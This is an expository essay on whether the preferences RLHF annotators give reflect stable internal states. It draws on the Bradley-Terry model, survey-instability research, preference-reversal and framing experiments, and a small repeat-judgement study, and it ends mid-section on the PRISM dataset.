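# Do the preferences that annotators give in RLHF reflect stable internal states?

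## What does RLHF assume about the people who compare answers?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a method for training language models on human judgements. People read two or more answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their picks, and the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Researchers first developed the method on simulated robots and Atari games, and it became a standard step in turning a raw text predictor into a chat assistant.

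RLHF appeals to developers because much of what they want from an answer, such as tact or clarity, has no formula or answer key. A person can often recognise the better of two answers without being able to state a rule for it. But a developer who trains on these choices treats each one as a somewhat noisy measurement of a value that the person already holds. Psychologists have long doubted that people hold a value ready for every question, and annotators (the people paid to compare or rate answers) may make hundreds or thousands of comparisons in one project. Whether their choices reflect stable internal states depends a good deal on what that phrase means, and the mathematics of the method settles only part of the question.

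### One prompt and two answers

Suppose a user writes that they have had a headache for three days and asks what to do. Answer A is four lines long and recommends rest, water, an ordinary painkiller, and seeing a doctor if the pain lasts past the weekend. Answer B is three paragraphs long. It opens with sympathy, goes through possible causes, and urges the user to see a doctor today.

When an annotator picks one of two answers to a prompt, the project records the prompt, both answers and the pick as a preference label. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), which describes how OpenAI trained its InstructGPT models, reports that a team of about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine answers at a time, so each ranking gave between 6 and 36 pairs. Collection interfaces vary, but Nathan Lambert says in *Lecture 8* of his course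 on RLHF that almost everyone reduces the result to one chosen and one rejected answer.

Next comes the reward model, which takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. The annotator never supplied a number, only a pick, so something has to connect the two. The usual connection is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula that Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo and to Bradley and Terry's formal treatment of 1952:

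$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,A) - r(x,B))}}$$

The left side is the probability that A wins the comparison. It depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change it. The probability is 50% when the scores are equal, 73% when A's score is higher by 1, and 95% when it is higher by 3.

Training adjusts the reward model to make the recorded picks as probable as possible. For each label, with $y_w$ the chosen answer and $y_l$ the rejected one, the loss is

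$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

If the reward model currently scores A 1 point above B, the loss is 0.31 when an annotator picks A and 1.31 when an annotator picks B. Each pick of A widens the gap with a gradient of size 0.27, and each pick of B narrows it with a gradient of size 0.73, so over many picks the updates cancel when 73% of the picks go to A. The reward model therefore learns how often people choose each answer, expressed on a different scale. That this number corresponds to anything in a person's head is a further claim.

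In the last step the developer trains the language model $\pi$ to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \right]$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before this step and $\beta$ sets the price of moving away from it. Raheja and Pochhi (2026), in *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, give the solution in closed form: the ideal policy multiplies the old odds of A against B by $e^{\text{gap}/\beta}$. For a gap of 1 that is a factor of 2.7 when $\beta$ is 1, and of about 22,000 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A choice that would have gone the other way 27 times in 100 can turn into something the model does nearly always. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, drops the separate reward model but keeps the Bradley-Terry formula, so it inherits whatever the formula takes for granted about annotators.

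### Five claims inside one assumption

Researchers differ in how much psychology they read into $r$. *Human-Aligned Skill Discovery* (2025), a paper on training agents from comparisons of their behaviour, describes modelling "the human's internal reward function", which is responsible for the stated preferences. Christiano, Leike and colleagues were more careful in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), which brought the method to deep learning. They wrote that the reward estimate can be interpreted as a preference predictor if one views it as a latent factor behind the person's judgements. Ouyang and colleagues claimed even less, describing their procedure as aligning a model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their labelers and researchers.

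The full-strength version, that preferences reflect stable internal states, packs together at least five claims:

1. A preference exists before the question. The annotator already favours brisk answers to worried people, or holds other values that settle the matter, and consults them.
2. It persists. Next Tuesday the same annotator, knowing the same things, would favour A again.
3. Equivalent questions reveal it. Showing B first, rewording the instruction or asking for two ratings in place of one choice leaves the result unchanged. The technical name for this is procedure invariance.
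4. It fits one ordering. An annotator who favours A over B and B over some third answer C also favours A over C, and one number per answer is enough to hold all of it.
5. Averaging over people recovers it. Where annotators differ, they err around a shared value, and more labels wash the errors out.

These claims can fail separately. Someone who has never thought about headache advice may form a preference on the spot, but form it from the same considerations each time. Their preference didn't exist beforehand, but it is persistent and procedure-invariant, and a reward model trained on their labels would be no worse. Someone else may give the same answers every week when the comparison is presented the same way, but switch whenever the longer answer comes first, so their preference is persistent but not procedure-invariant.

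The formula also assumes more than a consistent ordering. Score gaps add up, so if A beats B 73% of the time and B beats C 73% of the time, A must beat C 88% of the time. Fang and colleagues note that in such cases the model, like its close relatives, requires the rate at which A beats C to be at least as high as the larger of the other two. No set of scores can therefore reproduce a cycle in which A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

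Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) wrote *Position* to challenge the assumption, which they state in three parts: each person has a preference over a given response, the annotation task validly captures it, and aggregation recovers the true signal when annotators disagree. They accept this as a reasonable approximation when annotators share an understanding of what they are evaluating and hold views that last across time and context, and when the interface does not systematically distort those views. They also grant that many RLHF tasks plausibly meet these conditions, especially those where one answer is clearly better. Their doubts concern ambiguous and value-laden comparisons. The dispute is therefore largely about what share of labels comes from each kind of comparison, and how far the conditions fail in the ambiguous and value-laden ones.

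A label may reflect more than the labeler's own preferences. Ouyang and colleagues asked labelers to infer what the author of the prompt wanted, so each choice was partly a guess about someone else. They also told labelers to put helpfulness first when producing training data, but truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. The same person could therefore be right to prefer one answer in the first task and the other in the second. Labels like these express a judgement under a set of instructions, so at most we can expect the judgement to be stable while the instructions stay the same.

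Interfaces also differ in whether they let people report no preference. In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, people compared video clips one or two seconds long. They could call two clips equally good, which the researchers recorded as an even split, or say that they could not compare them, and the researchers then discarded the pair. According to Lambert, the eight-point scale that Anthropic used for early Claude models had no midpoint. An annotator with no view still had to favor one answer, and the resulting label looks the same as one that reflects a real preference.

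### How much inconsistency the formula allows

One annotator reversing one choice does not refute the assumption, at least if the probability in the Bradley-Terry formula describes a single person. An annotator who picks A with probability $p$ will make the same pick on two independent occasions with probability $p^2 + (1-p)^2$. For a gap of 1, this is $0.73^2 + 0.27^2$, or about 61%, which is not far above the 50% that coin flips would give.

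Christiano and colleagues also assumed a 10% chance that the person responds uniformly at random, reasoning that human raters make some errors however large the difference in reward. The table shows the consequences with and without this assumption.

| Score gap | Chance of picking the better-scored answer | Same pick on two independent occasions | Same pick, with 10% random responses |
|---|---|---|---|
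| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 62% | 53% | 52% |
| 1 | 73% | 61% | 59% |
| 2 | 88% | 79% | 73% |
| 3 | 95% | 91% | 83% |

A study finding that annotators repeat their choices 80% of the time is therefore not enough to contradict the formula, because the expected rate depends on how far apart the two answers' scores are. Under the formula, reversals must become rarer as that gap grows. For a given gap, the chance of a reversal can't depend on where the answers appear on the screen, how the instruction is worded, or what the annotator read a minute earlier.

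Some of these assumptions can be relaxed. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (Sun, Shen and Ton, 2024) points out that a developer mostly needs the reward model to rank answers correctly, not to give exact percentages. The paper replaces the logistic curve with the looser condition that the chance of a correct label is at least 50% and rises, along a curve of any shape, with the gap between the answers' true scores. This condition still assumes that each answer has a fixed true score. It also assumes away the worrying case in which the presentation leads annotators to choose the lower-valued answer more often than not.

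*B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from comparisons, describes the standard set-up as assuming a "stochastic teacher" who follows the Bradley-Terry model, and warns that not knowing the teacher's actual irrationality or systematic bias could lead to poor inference. Ghafouri and colleagues make a stronger version of this criticism. They accept that an annotator who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference that can be used for training, but object that the formula does not distinguish this annotator from one who has no view, or one whose picks follow surface wording or presentation order. The objection seems right, though the second case is worse. Random picks pull the fitted gap between the answers' scores towards zero, which fairly describes someone with no view. Picks that follow a cue produce a gap that looks like a preference between the answers but is really a preference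 for the cue.

### One wavering annotator or many steady ones

Bradley-Terry is a random utility model, in which a choice reflects a fixed underlying value plus random variation. The momentary appeal of answer A is $r_A + \varepsilon_A$, that of answer B is $r_B + \varepsilon_B$, and the person picks the answer with the larger appeal. If the two $\varepsilon$ terms are independent draws from the same Gumbel distribution (a bell-like curve with a longer right tail), the Bradley-Terry formula follows exactly. The derivation does not specify whether the randomness comes from variation between occasions in one person or from variation between people.

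The idea began as a model of one person's judgments. In *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed that someone judging weights or handwriting is "not consistent in his comparative judgments from one occasion to the next". He inferred that each specimen produces a reaction that fluctuates around a most common value, and he required a single observer to compare each pair enough times to show how often one was ranked above the other. Extending the law to a group whose members each judged every pair once took an additional assumption, which Thurstone thought safe only if the group "is not split in some curious way with prejudices" about the specimens.

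The economist Daniel McFadden, recalling his work on travel demand in Access Magazine, explains choice probabilities by differences in taste between people, which lead them to choose different options out of self-interest. His team forecast that the San Francisco area's new rail system would carry 6.3% of work trips. The official forecast was about 15%, and the actual share was 6.2%. McFadden adds that his team was partly right for the wrong reasons, since they had overestimated how far people would walk to a station. Even an accurate forecast of this kind can't show whether each commuter chose consistently, because ridership is the same whether 6% of workers always take the train or every worker takes it on 6% of days.

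Christiano and colleagues wrote their model in the within-person form, in which the human's probability of preferring a clip depends on its latent reward. Sun and colleagues describe a population reading, which they call the canonical interpretation. It assumes that every answer has a fixed true utility, and that annotator $a$ adds a personal bias $b(x,y,a)$ to it and then always picks the answer with the higher total. The only randomness is in which annotator the project draws. If the differences in bias follow a logistic distribution, the result is again the Bradley-Terry formula. Sun and colleagues note that one can also derive the formula from fixed scores and a random comparison.

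For the headache pair, with a gap of 1, both readings predict that if each annotator labels the pair once, 73% of labels will favour A and two different annotators will agree 61% of the time. The predictions differ when the same annotator labels the pair twice. On the within-person reading, with scores common to everyone, annotators agree with themselves 61% of the time, as often as they agree with each other. On the population reading, they agree with themselves every time.

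Ordinary training data cannot show which of these two readings is correct. Ouyang and colleagues report that their training labelers agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, which corresponds to a typical gap of about 1.6 under either reading. They also found that reward models predicted the choices of labelers left out of training with 69.6% accuracy, nearly as high as the 72.4% for labelers included in it. This suggests that the labelers' preferences have a sizeable shared component, though all of them worked from the same instructions and had passed the same screening test. It is almost no evidence of whether any one labeler would repeat a choice. Testing that requires showing people the same pair again, which Ghafouri and colleagues observe is rarely done in the widely used datasets.

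Repeated comparisons could provide evidence against each reading. If annotators regularly reverse their own choices on identical pairs, beyond occasional misclicks, they cannot always be following their own fixed totals, as the population reading assumes. Any of three results would count against the within-person reading with common scores: annotators agree with themselves far more often than with each other, they reverse as often between a good answer and a terrible one as between two near-equals, or their reversals mostly favor one position when the experimenter swaps the order. The last result would also count against the population reading, unless the bias term is allowed to depend on the order, in which case it no longer depends only on the annotator and the answer.

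Annotators' preferences probably vary both between people and within each person. If the variation is mainly between people whose own preferences are stable, a developer can fit separate reward models to different groups or individuals. If it is mainly within people, personalisation would help little because each person has few stable preferences to fit.

### Instability, error and disagreement

A surprising label can still be stable. Suppose that answer B also gives a maximum daily dose of painkiller that is twice the safe limit, and that an annotator who does not know the limit prefers B for its warmth. Asked again next month, the annotator still prefers B. This preference is stable but rests on a factual error. Repeating the question will not reveal the error, but consulting a pharmacist or a reference book would. If the annotator then learns the correct limit and switches to A, the record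 shows a reversal, but it would be odd to call it noise, because the annotator's knowledge changed while their preference for safe advice did not. A preference is unstable in the relevant sense when the same person, with the same instructions and knowledge, chooses differently.

Annotators can disagree with each other even if each one's preferences are stable. One may always want the short answer and another always the sympathetic one. A single score may not represent them both, but that is a problem for the claims about ordering and averaging, not the claim about persistence. They may also have read the word "helpful" differently, one as "informative" and the other as "emotionally supportive". Ghafouri and colleagues call this measurement non-invariance, and they stress that consistency checks alone cannot detect it, because each annotator applies a private reading of the criterion consistently.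 High test-retest agreement (the share of comparisons on which the same person makes the same choice twice) is therefore compatible with annotators who are misinformed or who are answering different questions. Low agreement is stronger evidence against persistence, provided the answers were far enough apart that the formula did not already predict it.

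## Do people hold preferences before they are asked?

Long before RLHF, survey researchers were asking the same people the same question more than once. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported on a panel of American voters who had answered identical policy questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical question, only about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin.

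Converse found that these voters' 1956 answers predicted their 1960 answers just as well as their 1958 answers did. If the voters had been gradually changing their minds, the 1958 answers should have predicted better, because less time had passed. He inferred that a minority held fixed opinions and that nearly everyone else was answering at random. This model fitted one question almost perfectly, on whether government or private business should handle things like housing and electric power. He estimated that under 20% of people had a real opinion on it. The model fitted the other questions less well, which he attributed to a small third group who had really changed their minds.

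A non-attitude is an answer from someone who holds no view on the matter. *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) summarises Converse's argument that such people politely pick one of the options in front of them, almost at random. But the same voters reported their party loyalty far more consistently than their views on policy, and those who had brought up an issue unprompted elsewhere in the interview were nearly as consistent on that issue as on party.

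### Vague people or vague questions

A 65% agreement rate between two interviews on a two-sided question could mean that most voters have no opinion or that all of them have one. If 30% have a fixed view and 70% flip coins, the expected rate is 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.5, or 65%. If everyone has a real leaning, with half on each side, and reports it correctly 77% of the time, the expected rate is 0.77² + 0.23², which is also about 65%. A third interview doesn't help distinguish these explanations, because both predict that just under half of the panel will take the same side all three times.

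Achen (1975), in *Mass Political Attitudes and the Survey Response*, argued that voters with settled attitudes may still answer surveys inconsistently, because vague questions and response categories leave them unsure which answer fits. He estimated the size of this measurement error, applied it to the main earlier study, and attributed nearly all the inconsistency there to the questions rather than the voters.

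If people's answers vary because of measurement error around a real attitude, averaging answers to several questions should help, since independent errors tend to cancel and the attitude remains. Suppose that answers to a single question correlate at 0.4 between two interviews, and that ten such questions all measure the same attitude with independent errors. The average of the ten should then correlate at 0.87. The political scientist Ansolabehere lists vague concepts, confusing wording and inattentive respondents among the sources of measurement error. In 2008, he, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder found that averages over many questions on a topic were far more stable than single answers. Scales built from as many as 25 questions can match the stability of party identification.

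Stable averages across many policy questions are good evidence against the view that most voters have no views about policy, but weaker evidence that they have an opinion on each question. A person who is generally suspicious of government spending will produce a stable average across 25 questions about spending, even if they had never thought about most of them and would answer several differently next week. Critics of the measurement-error account also point out that answers to a single question about party identification are as stable as these averages. That would be odd if vague questions were the only reason answers are unstable.

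Zaller and Feldman's more basic complaint is that nobody had explained what measurement error consists of or what produces it, even though estimates typically attribute half or more of the variation in answers to it. Without such an explanation, they say, the term is little more than another name for unexplained variance.

A recent set of experiments puts both explanations in doubt. Jenke and King (2026), in *Who's to Blame for Survey Instability*, mostly used questions in which people choose between two profiles, such as two candidates described by a list of attributes. They asked the same question twice in one survey, with several similar questions in between, which left no time for anyone's circumstances to change. In an earlier study with this design, none of 9,472 respondents mentioned seeing a repeat. Across 53 surveys, an average of 23% of people changed their answer. Jenke and King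 then rewrote four questions from a national election survey to remove known flaws. Instability rose slightly for two and fell slightly for the other two, and none of the changes was statistically significant.

They also reject non-attitudes as the main explanation, because decades of research have found that people hold real preferences on many topics and rarely change them without a reason. They attribute much of the instability to "intrinsic human stochasticity", meaning that people choose somewhat at random even when their preferences are real and the questions are clear. The Bradley-Terry model makes a similar assumption about a single person. Its formula gives a 77% repeat rate for a score gap of about 1.9, so on this evidence a developer could treat unstable answers as noise that the method already allows for.

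The design is also the closest to annotation among these surveys, since respondents must choose between two described options. But a repeat rate under identical conditions can only measure random variation, not whether people's preferences would survive a change in the question.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

*Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) compared people's choices between bets with the prices they put on them. In one pair, the safe bet offered a 99% chance to win \$4 and a 1% chance to lose \$1. The long shot offered a 33% chance to win \$16 and a 67% chance to lose \$2. The two bets pay almost the same on average, \$3.95 and \$3.94. In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named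 the lowest price at which they would sell each.

Someone who would rather play the safe bet should ask at least as much for it. The students' answers, over six pairs, came out like this:

| | Asked more for the safe bet | Asked more for the long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the safe bet | 8.5% | 42.5% |
| Chose the long shot | 3.1% | 45.9% |

Participants chose the safe bet over the long shot about half the time, but they put a higher price on the long shot nearly nine times in ten. Of the 173 participants, 127 priced the long shot higher every time they had chosen the safe bet.

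Could this be random error around a single true preference? Lichtenstein and Slovic tested that directly. They supposed that a share $p$ of the true preferences favour the safe bet, and that people misreport these preferences at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. If $a$ and $b$ are the top two cells of the table and $c$ and $d$ the bottom two, it follows that

$$p(1-p) = \frac{ad - bc}{(a+d)-(b+c)}$$

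The table gives a value of about 0.29 for $p(1-p)$, which is impossible because $p(1-p)$ is at most 0.25, when $p$ is one half. Their two other experiments also gave impossible values. Because the choices split about evenly, random error should also have produced reversals in both directions at similar rates, but the rates were 42.5% and 3.1%.

The students also rated the strength of their preference in each choice from 1 ("slight") to 4 ("very strong"). The average was about 3 both for choices they later reversed and for choices they kept. A random utility model predicts reversals mainly when the two options are nearly tied, but the students did not report near ties.

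Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people start from different places when pricing and choosing. Someone naming a price begins with the amount they could win and adjusts it downwards for the odds, usually by too little, which inflates the price of the long shot. A choice between two bets has no such starting point, and the odds weigh more heavily. One student explained that he had looked at the odds when choosing and at the points on offer when pricing, "which gave me two different perspectives on the problem". The size of the effect also depended on which price students were asked for. When they named the most they would pay for a bet, instead of a selling price, 27% of responses were reversals in the predicted direction and 13% in the other.

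Something similar could happen in a project that collects choices between answers in one task and ratings of single answers in another. Annotators may consistently choose one answer over another in the first task, yet consistently rate the other answer higher in the second.

### Saving 200 people or letting 400 die

Unlike the betting experiments, which changed the task, Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, changed only its description. They asked students to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 read that the first programme would save 200 people, while the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another group of 155 read about the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths: under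 the first, 400 people would die, while the second had a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose the certain option.

Each student saw only one version, so the experiment could not show any individual changing their mind. But if the groups were otherwise alike, at least half of the students would have chosen differently had they read the other description. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the shift to a change in the reference point. People count lives saved as gains and deaths as losses, and they tend to play safe with gains but gamble to avoid losses.

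In a less famous pair of problems from the same paper, the effect goes away when people see the combined outcomes of their choices. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two decisions together: first between a sure gain of \$240 and a 25% chance of \$1,000, then between a sure loss of \$750 and a 75% chance of losing \$1,000. Most (73%) chose the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25% chance of winning \$240 and a 75% chance of losing \$760. The opposite combination gives a 25% chance of winning \$250 and a 75% chance of losing \$750, which is better in every respect, but 3% chose it. When another 86 people saw the two combinations already added up, all of them picked the better one.

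So people can agree unanimously once they see that one option is better, and how the options are described matters most when it takes effort to see that. Most people prefer \$250 to \$240 before anyone asks them, but that preference didn't affect their answers to the original question because they had not done the sum.

### The reasons people give

Experiments published in 1977 by the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson suggest that asking people to explain their choices is a poor way to separate real preferences from artefacts. Posing as consumer researchers in a shop, they asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and almost everyone denied that it could have mattered.

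The direction of this bias varies. *Right-side Bias in Choosing an Item from Identical Objects* recounts experiments with pens, chairs and other objects in which people favoured the middle. Because the stockings were identical, something other than quality had to decide the choice, so the result can't show that position would outweigh a real difference. Nisbett and Wilson say that people may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking foolish.

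In another of their experiments, students did have something to judge, an interview with a teacher who had a European accent. Half saw a film in which he acted warmly, and half saw one in which he acted coldly. His looks and accent were essentially the same in both films, yet most of those who saw the warm version found them attractive and most of those who saw the cold version found them irritating. The second group insisted that his accent and mannerisms had made them like him less, but the experiment showed that disliking him had made them find these traits irritating. An annotator who rates an answer separately for accuracy and tone could likewise let an overall impression influence both ratings without noticing, and then write a sincere but mistaken justification. Choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that an experimenter has swapped their choice for the option they rejected,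 is another reason to doubt such explanations.

### How people might build a preference

A theory of people's preferences has to explain both random changes in their answers and changes that depend on the question. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, Paul Slovic argued in his 1995 work on "the construction of preference" that people form a preference while answering, from whichever considerations seem relevant, rather than consulting a complete ranking they already hold. Ghafouri and colleagues also find this view in a 1993 book by John Payne and colleagues.

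Zaller and Feldman turned this into a model of survey answers, which Zaller developed further in a book of the same year. They call a reason for favouring one side of an issue a consideration, and most people hold considerations on both sides of most issues. They cite a man whom the political scientist Jennifer Hochschild interviewed about whether the government should guarantee incomes. He thought that most rich people didn't deserve their wealth, but he was also angry at people who claimed welfare and refused to work. On Zaller and Feldman's account, such a person answers from the considerations that come to mind at that moment, and the question itself helps to determine which ones do. He had plenty of views, so calling his answer a non-attitude seems wrong, but so does calling it a noisy report of his true attitude, because it isn't clear that he had one.

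In the headache example, suppose an annotator could, given enough time, think of ten relevant points, six favouring the short answer A and four favouring the sympathetic answer B. They recall three at random and go with the majority. They will pick A two times in three, and on two occasions they will make the same choice 56% of the time. Now suppose the instructions mention warmth, so that one of the points for B always comes to mind. A then wins only if both of the other points favour it, which happens 42% of the time. The annotator now usually picks B, although the ten points in memory are the same. If nine of the ten had favoured A, the annotator would have picked A every time, with or without the reminder.

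This model accounts for a Cold War survey experiment that neither Converse's theory nor Achen's easily explains. When interviewers asked half the sample whether the United States should admit communist reporters, 37% agreed. They first asked the other half whether Russia should admit American reporters, which most people favoured, and 73% of that half then agreed to admit communist reporters. Pure guessing or random error around a fixed attitude would give the same result in either order, but a prior question that brings fairness to mind could easily produce the difference.

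Query theory gives a more detailed account of how order matters. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed it in 2007 to explain why owners typically ask more for an object than buyers will pay. In their account, owners and buyers both think of reasons for having the object and reasons against, one set at a time. They come up with more reasons for whichever side they consider first, partly because those reasons interfere with thinking of reasons for the other side. Owners start with the reasons for having the object, and buyers start with the reasons against.

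Suppose an owner and a buyer could each eventually list the same five reasons for having an item and five against, but each thinks of four reasons in answer to the first question they consider and only two in answer to the second. The owner, who starts with the reasons for, has four for and two against. The buyer starts with the reasons against and has the reverse, so they name different prices. Johnson and colleagues asked people to list their reasons as they thought of them, and sellers did tend to list favourable ones earlier. When people were told to consider the two questions in the opposite order, the difference between buying and selling prices shrank or disappeared. This second result is stronger evidence that the order affects the price, because people might list reasons only to justify a price they have already chosen.

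These theories still allow for much stability. In the headache example, the annotator's considerations stay the same from week to week, as does their overall tendency to favour A when nothing sways the choice. Stable averages over many questions therefore don't decide between Achen and the constructed-preference theorists, because repeated samples from a fixed stock of considerations also produce stable averages. They disagree about whether people hold a stable ranking of the options or only stable considerations from which they construct one.

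The sampling account also has trouble explaining Jenke and King's results. They put the same question just before both appearances of a repeated question, to try to make the same things come to mind each time, and report that this didn't reduce instability. Recall may vary for reasons that a preceding question can't control, but a theory that relies on unobserved recall may be open to the complaint that Zaller and Feldman made about measurement error.

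### Whether experience settles preferences

Most of these experiments put people in unfamiliar situations. Few students have ever had to set a selling price for a bet. The economist Charles Plott, who with David Grether had brought the betting reversals to economists' attention in 1979, later argued that this unfamiliarity explains much of the inconsistency in people's choices. His discovered preference hypothesis, published in 1996, holds that people have consistent preferences but may need practice, incentives and feedback to find out what they are. In his account, people respond impulsively to a strange task at first, and their choices become more coherent as they learn the consequences.

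Lichtenstein and Slovic had already tried giving people practice and incentives. In their third experiment, 14 students played for real money after long individual instructions. The students made each choice and set each price three times, and the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers before each final one. Still, 32% of the final responses were reversals in the predicted direction, against 5% in the other. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, they then took the experiment to a Las Vegas casino, where patrons used to gambling with their own money also reversed their preferences.

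Plott's defenders can reply that gamblers practise placing bets but not pricing them, and that inconsistent prices don't lose them money at the tables. The third experiment offers some support for this. Afterwards the experimenter interviewed 11 of the students and pointed out the inconsistency. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three more did so after hearing how someone could repeatedly take their money by selling them the long shot at their high price, swapping it for the safe bet they preferred, and buying that back at their low price. The other two refused. It is hard to say whether the nine had discovered a preference or had given in to an increasingly insistent experimenter.

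A similar ambiguity would arise with annotators. Someone who has compared a thousand pairs of answers may well become consistent, but they could do so by adopting a rule of thumb, such as favouring the answer with fewer hedges. Their later choices would then be stable, but that wouldn't show that they held the preference at the start. They would also have had a lot of practice and perhaps very little feedback, since annotators rarely learn how an answer worked out for the person who asked.

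### What this predicts for annotation

These results fit the distinction Ghafouri and colleagues draw between clear comparisons and ambiguous or value-laden ones, such as those involving political neutrality, emotional support or controversial advice. Annotators' choices should be stable when the better answer is as obvious as \$250 over \$240. Plott's hypothesis and the findings on voters who cared about an issue suggest that choices should also be more stable on familiar matters. Choices should be least stable when the matter is new to the annotator, involves conflicting values, or the answers are close.

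This is still a prediction about annotators. The evidence for it comes from voters, students, shoppers and gamblers, whose tasks differed from comparing two finished pieces of text. Ghafouri and colleagues themselves say that such a comparison can be more direct than answering an abstract policy question. An annotator can reread both answers, while a voter has to rely mostly on memory.

The Bradley-Terry model also predicts more reversals between close answers, so finding them would not show that annotators construct their preferences. The constructed-preference view makes two riskier predictions: that annotators will sometimes reverse choices they felt strongly about, as the students with the bets did, and that their reversals will depend on the wording, order or format of the comparison.

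## Do annotators give the same answer twice?

The simplest way to test whether a preference persists is to show someone the same two answers again. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of personalised chatbot answers, did this on a small scale. Its 87 participants supplied questions they had recently asked ChatGPT, along with facts about their lives. For each question, a language model wrote two answers, only one of which used those facts. Participants said which answer they would rather receive, on a five-point scale from "A much better" through "about the same" to "B much better".

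Three days later, ten of the participants judged 75 of the same pairs again, with their earlier choices hidden. They favoured the same answer in 51 cases (68.0%). They did so in 34 of the 46 cases (73.9%) where they had first called that answer much better, and in 17 of the 29 (58.6%) where they had called it only slightly better.

Unfamiliarity with the task, which Plott blamed in the case of the bets, is unlikely to explain this, because people were judging answers to their own questions. The answers in each pair also differed in content. From 100 of each person's questions, the researchers had a language model pick the 15 where the personal facts changed the answer most. But answers with very different content can still be about equally appealing, and participants as a group had no clear favourite. With the standard instructions for using personal facts, they preferred the personalised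 answer 39% of the time and the plain one 42%.

Seventy-five repeats are too few to estimate the rate precisely. The usual 95% interval runs from about 57% to 77%, and the uncertainty is larger than that because the repeats came from only ten people. Chance could easily account for the difference between strong and slight preferences. Some of the 24 failures may also not have been reversals, since a repeat answer of "about the same" counted as a failure. In the main study, 18% of answers were "about the same". If the same was true of the repeats, only ten or eleven of the failures were reversals.

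### From agreement to a flip rate

A developer who trains on these labels cares less about how often two labels match than about how often a single label is wrong. The flip rate $e$ is the probability that a recorded label is the reverse of the one the person's underlying preference would give. If flips are independent and equally likely on every pair, one can run the earlier formula for two independent picks backwards, from the agreement rate $A$ to the flip rate:

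$$A = (1-e)^2 + e^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad e = \frac{1 - \sqrt{2A - 1}}{2}$$

With $A$ at 0.68, the square root is 0.6 and the flip rate is 20%. In the Bradley-Terry model, a score gap of about 1.4 leads someone to pick the better-scored answer 80% of the time, so the overall rate is consistent with the formula.

Some pairs are surely harder than others, so the average flip rate is higher than the uniform calculation suggests. As the flip rate rises from zero, agreement falls quickly at first and then levels off near 50%. A mixture of easy and hard pairs therefore produces more agreement than uniform pairs with the same average flip rate, and the uniform calculation gives the lowest average that fits the data. At the other extreme, participants would never waver on 36% of pairs and would choose at random on the other 64%. That would also give 68% agreement, but with an average flip rate of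 32%.

| First answer | Same side on repeat | Flip rate if all pairs are alike | Highest average flip rate if pairs differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Much better | 73.9% | 15% | 26% |
| Slightly better | 58.6% | 29% | 41% |
| All | 68.0% | 20% | 32% |

In the table, every failure counts as a reversal. If 18% of the repeats were really ties, dropping them would lower the overall figure from 20% to just under 10%.

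Memory can have the opposite effect, making answers look more stable than they are. Someone who remembers choosing A on Monday may choose it again on Thursday to be consistent, so the match is not evidence that they would have chosen A afresh. If participants remembered and repeated 20% of their choices, the remaining 80% would have to agree only 60% of the time to give 68% overall, and the flip rate among those would be 28%. Three days is not long, and people may remember their own questions more easily than a stranger's, though Jenke and King's respondents seem not to have noticed repeats even within a single survey.

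This flip rate measures only the error that varies from one occasion to the next. Repeating a comparison can't reveal an error that the annotator makes every time, such as habitually picking the left-hand answer when the answers stay in the same positions.

The distinction between agreement and flip rate matters when people use repeats to judge a reward model. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports that its model predicted 72.8% of strong preferences correctly, and describes this as approaching the 73.9% rate at which participants agreed with themselves. But self-agreement compares two noisy labels, while accuracy compares one noisy label with a prediction. If strong preferences flip 15% of the time, a model that predicted everyone's underlying preference perfectly would match 85% of the labels, well above 72.8%. The ceiling would be as low as 74% only in the extreme case where some answers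 are coin tosses and the rest never flip.

### The same greeting scored 10, 50 and 100

The PRISM dataset, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues published in 2024, contains people's conversations with language models and the scores they gave the answers on a 100-point scale. Ghafouri and colleagues searched it for pairs of nearly identical prompts from the same person, and called a pair inconsistent if the two scores differed by 15 points or more.

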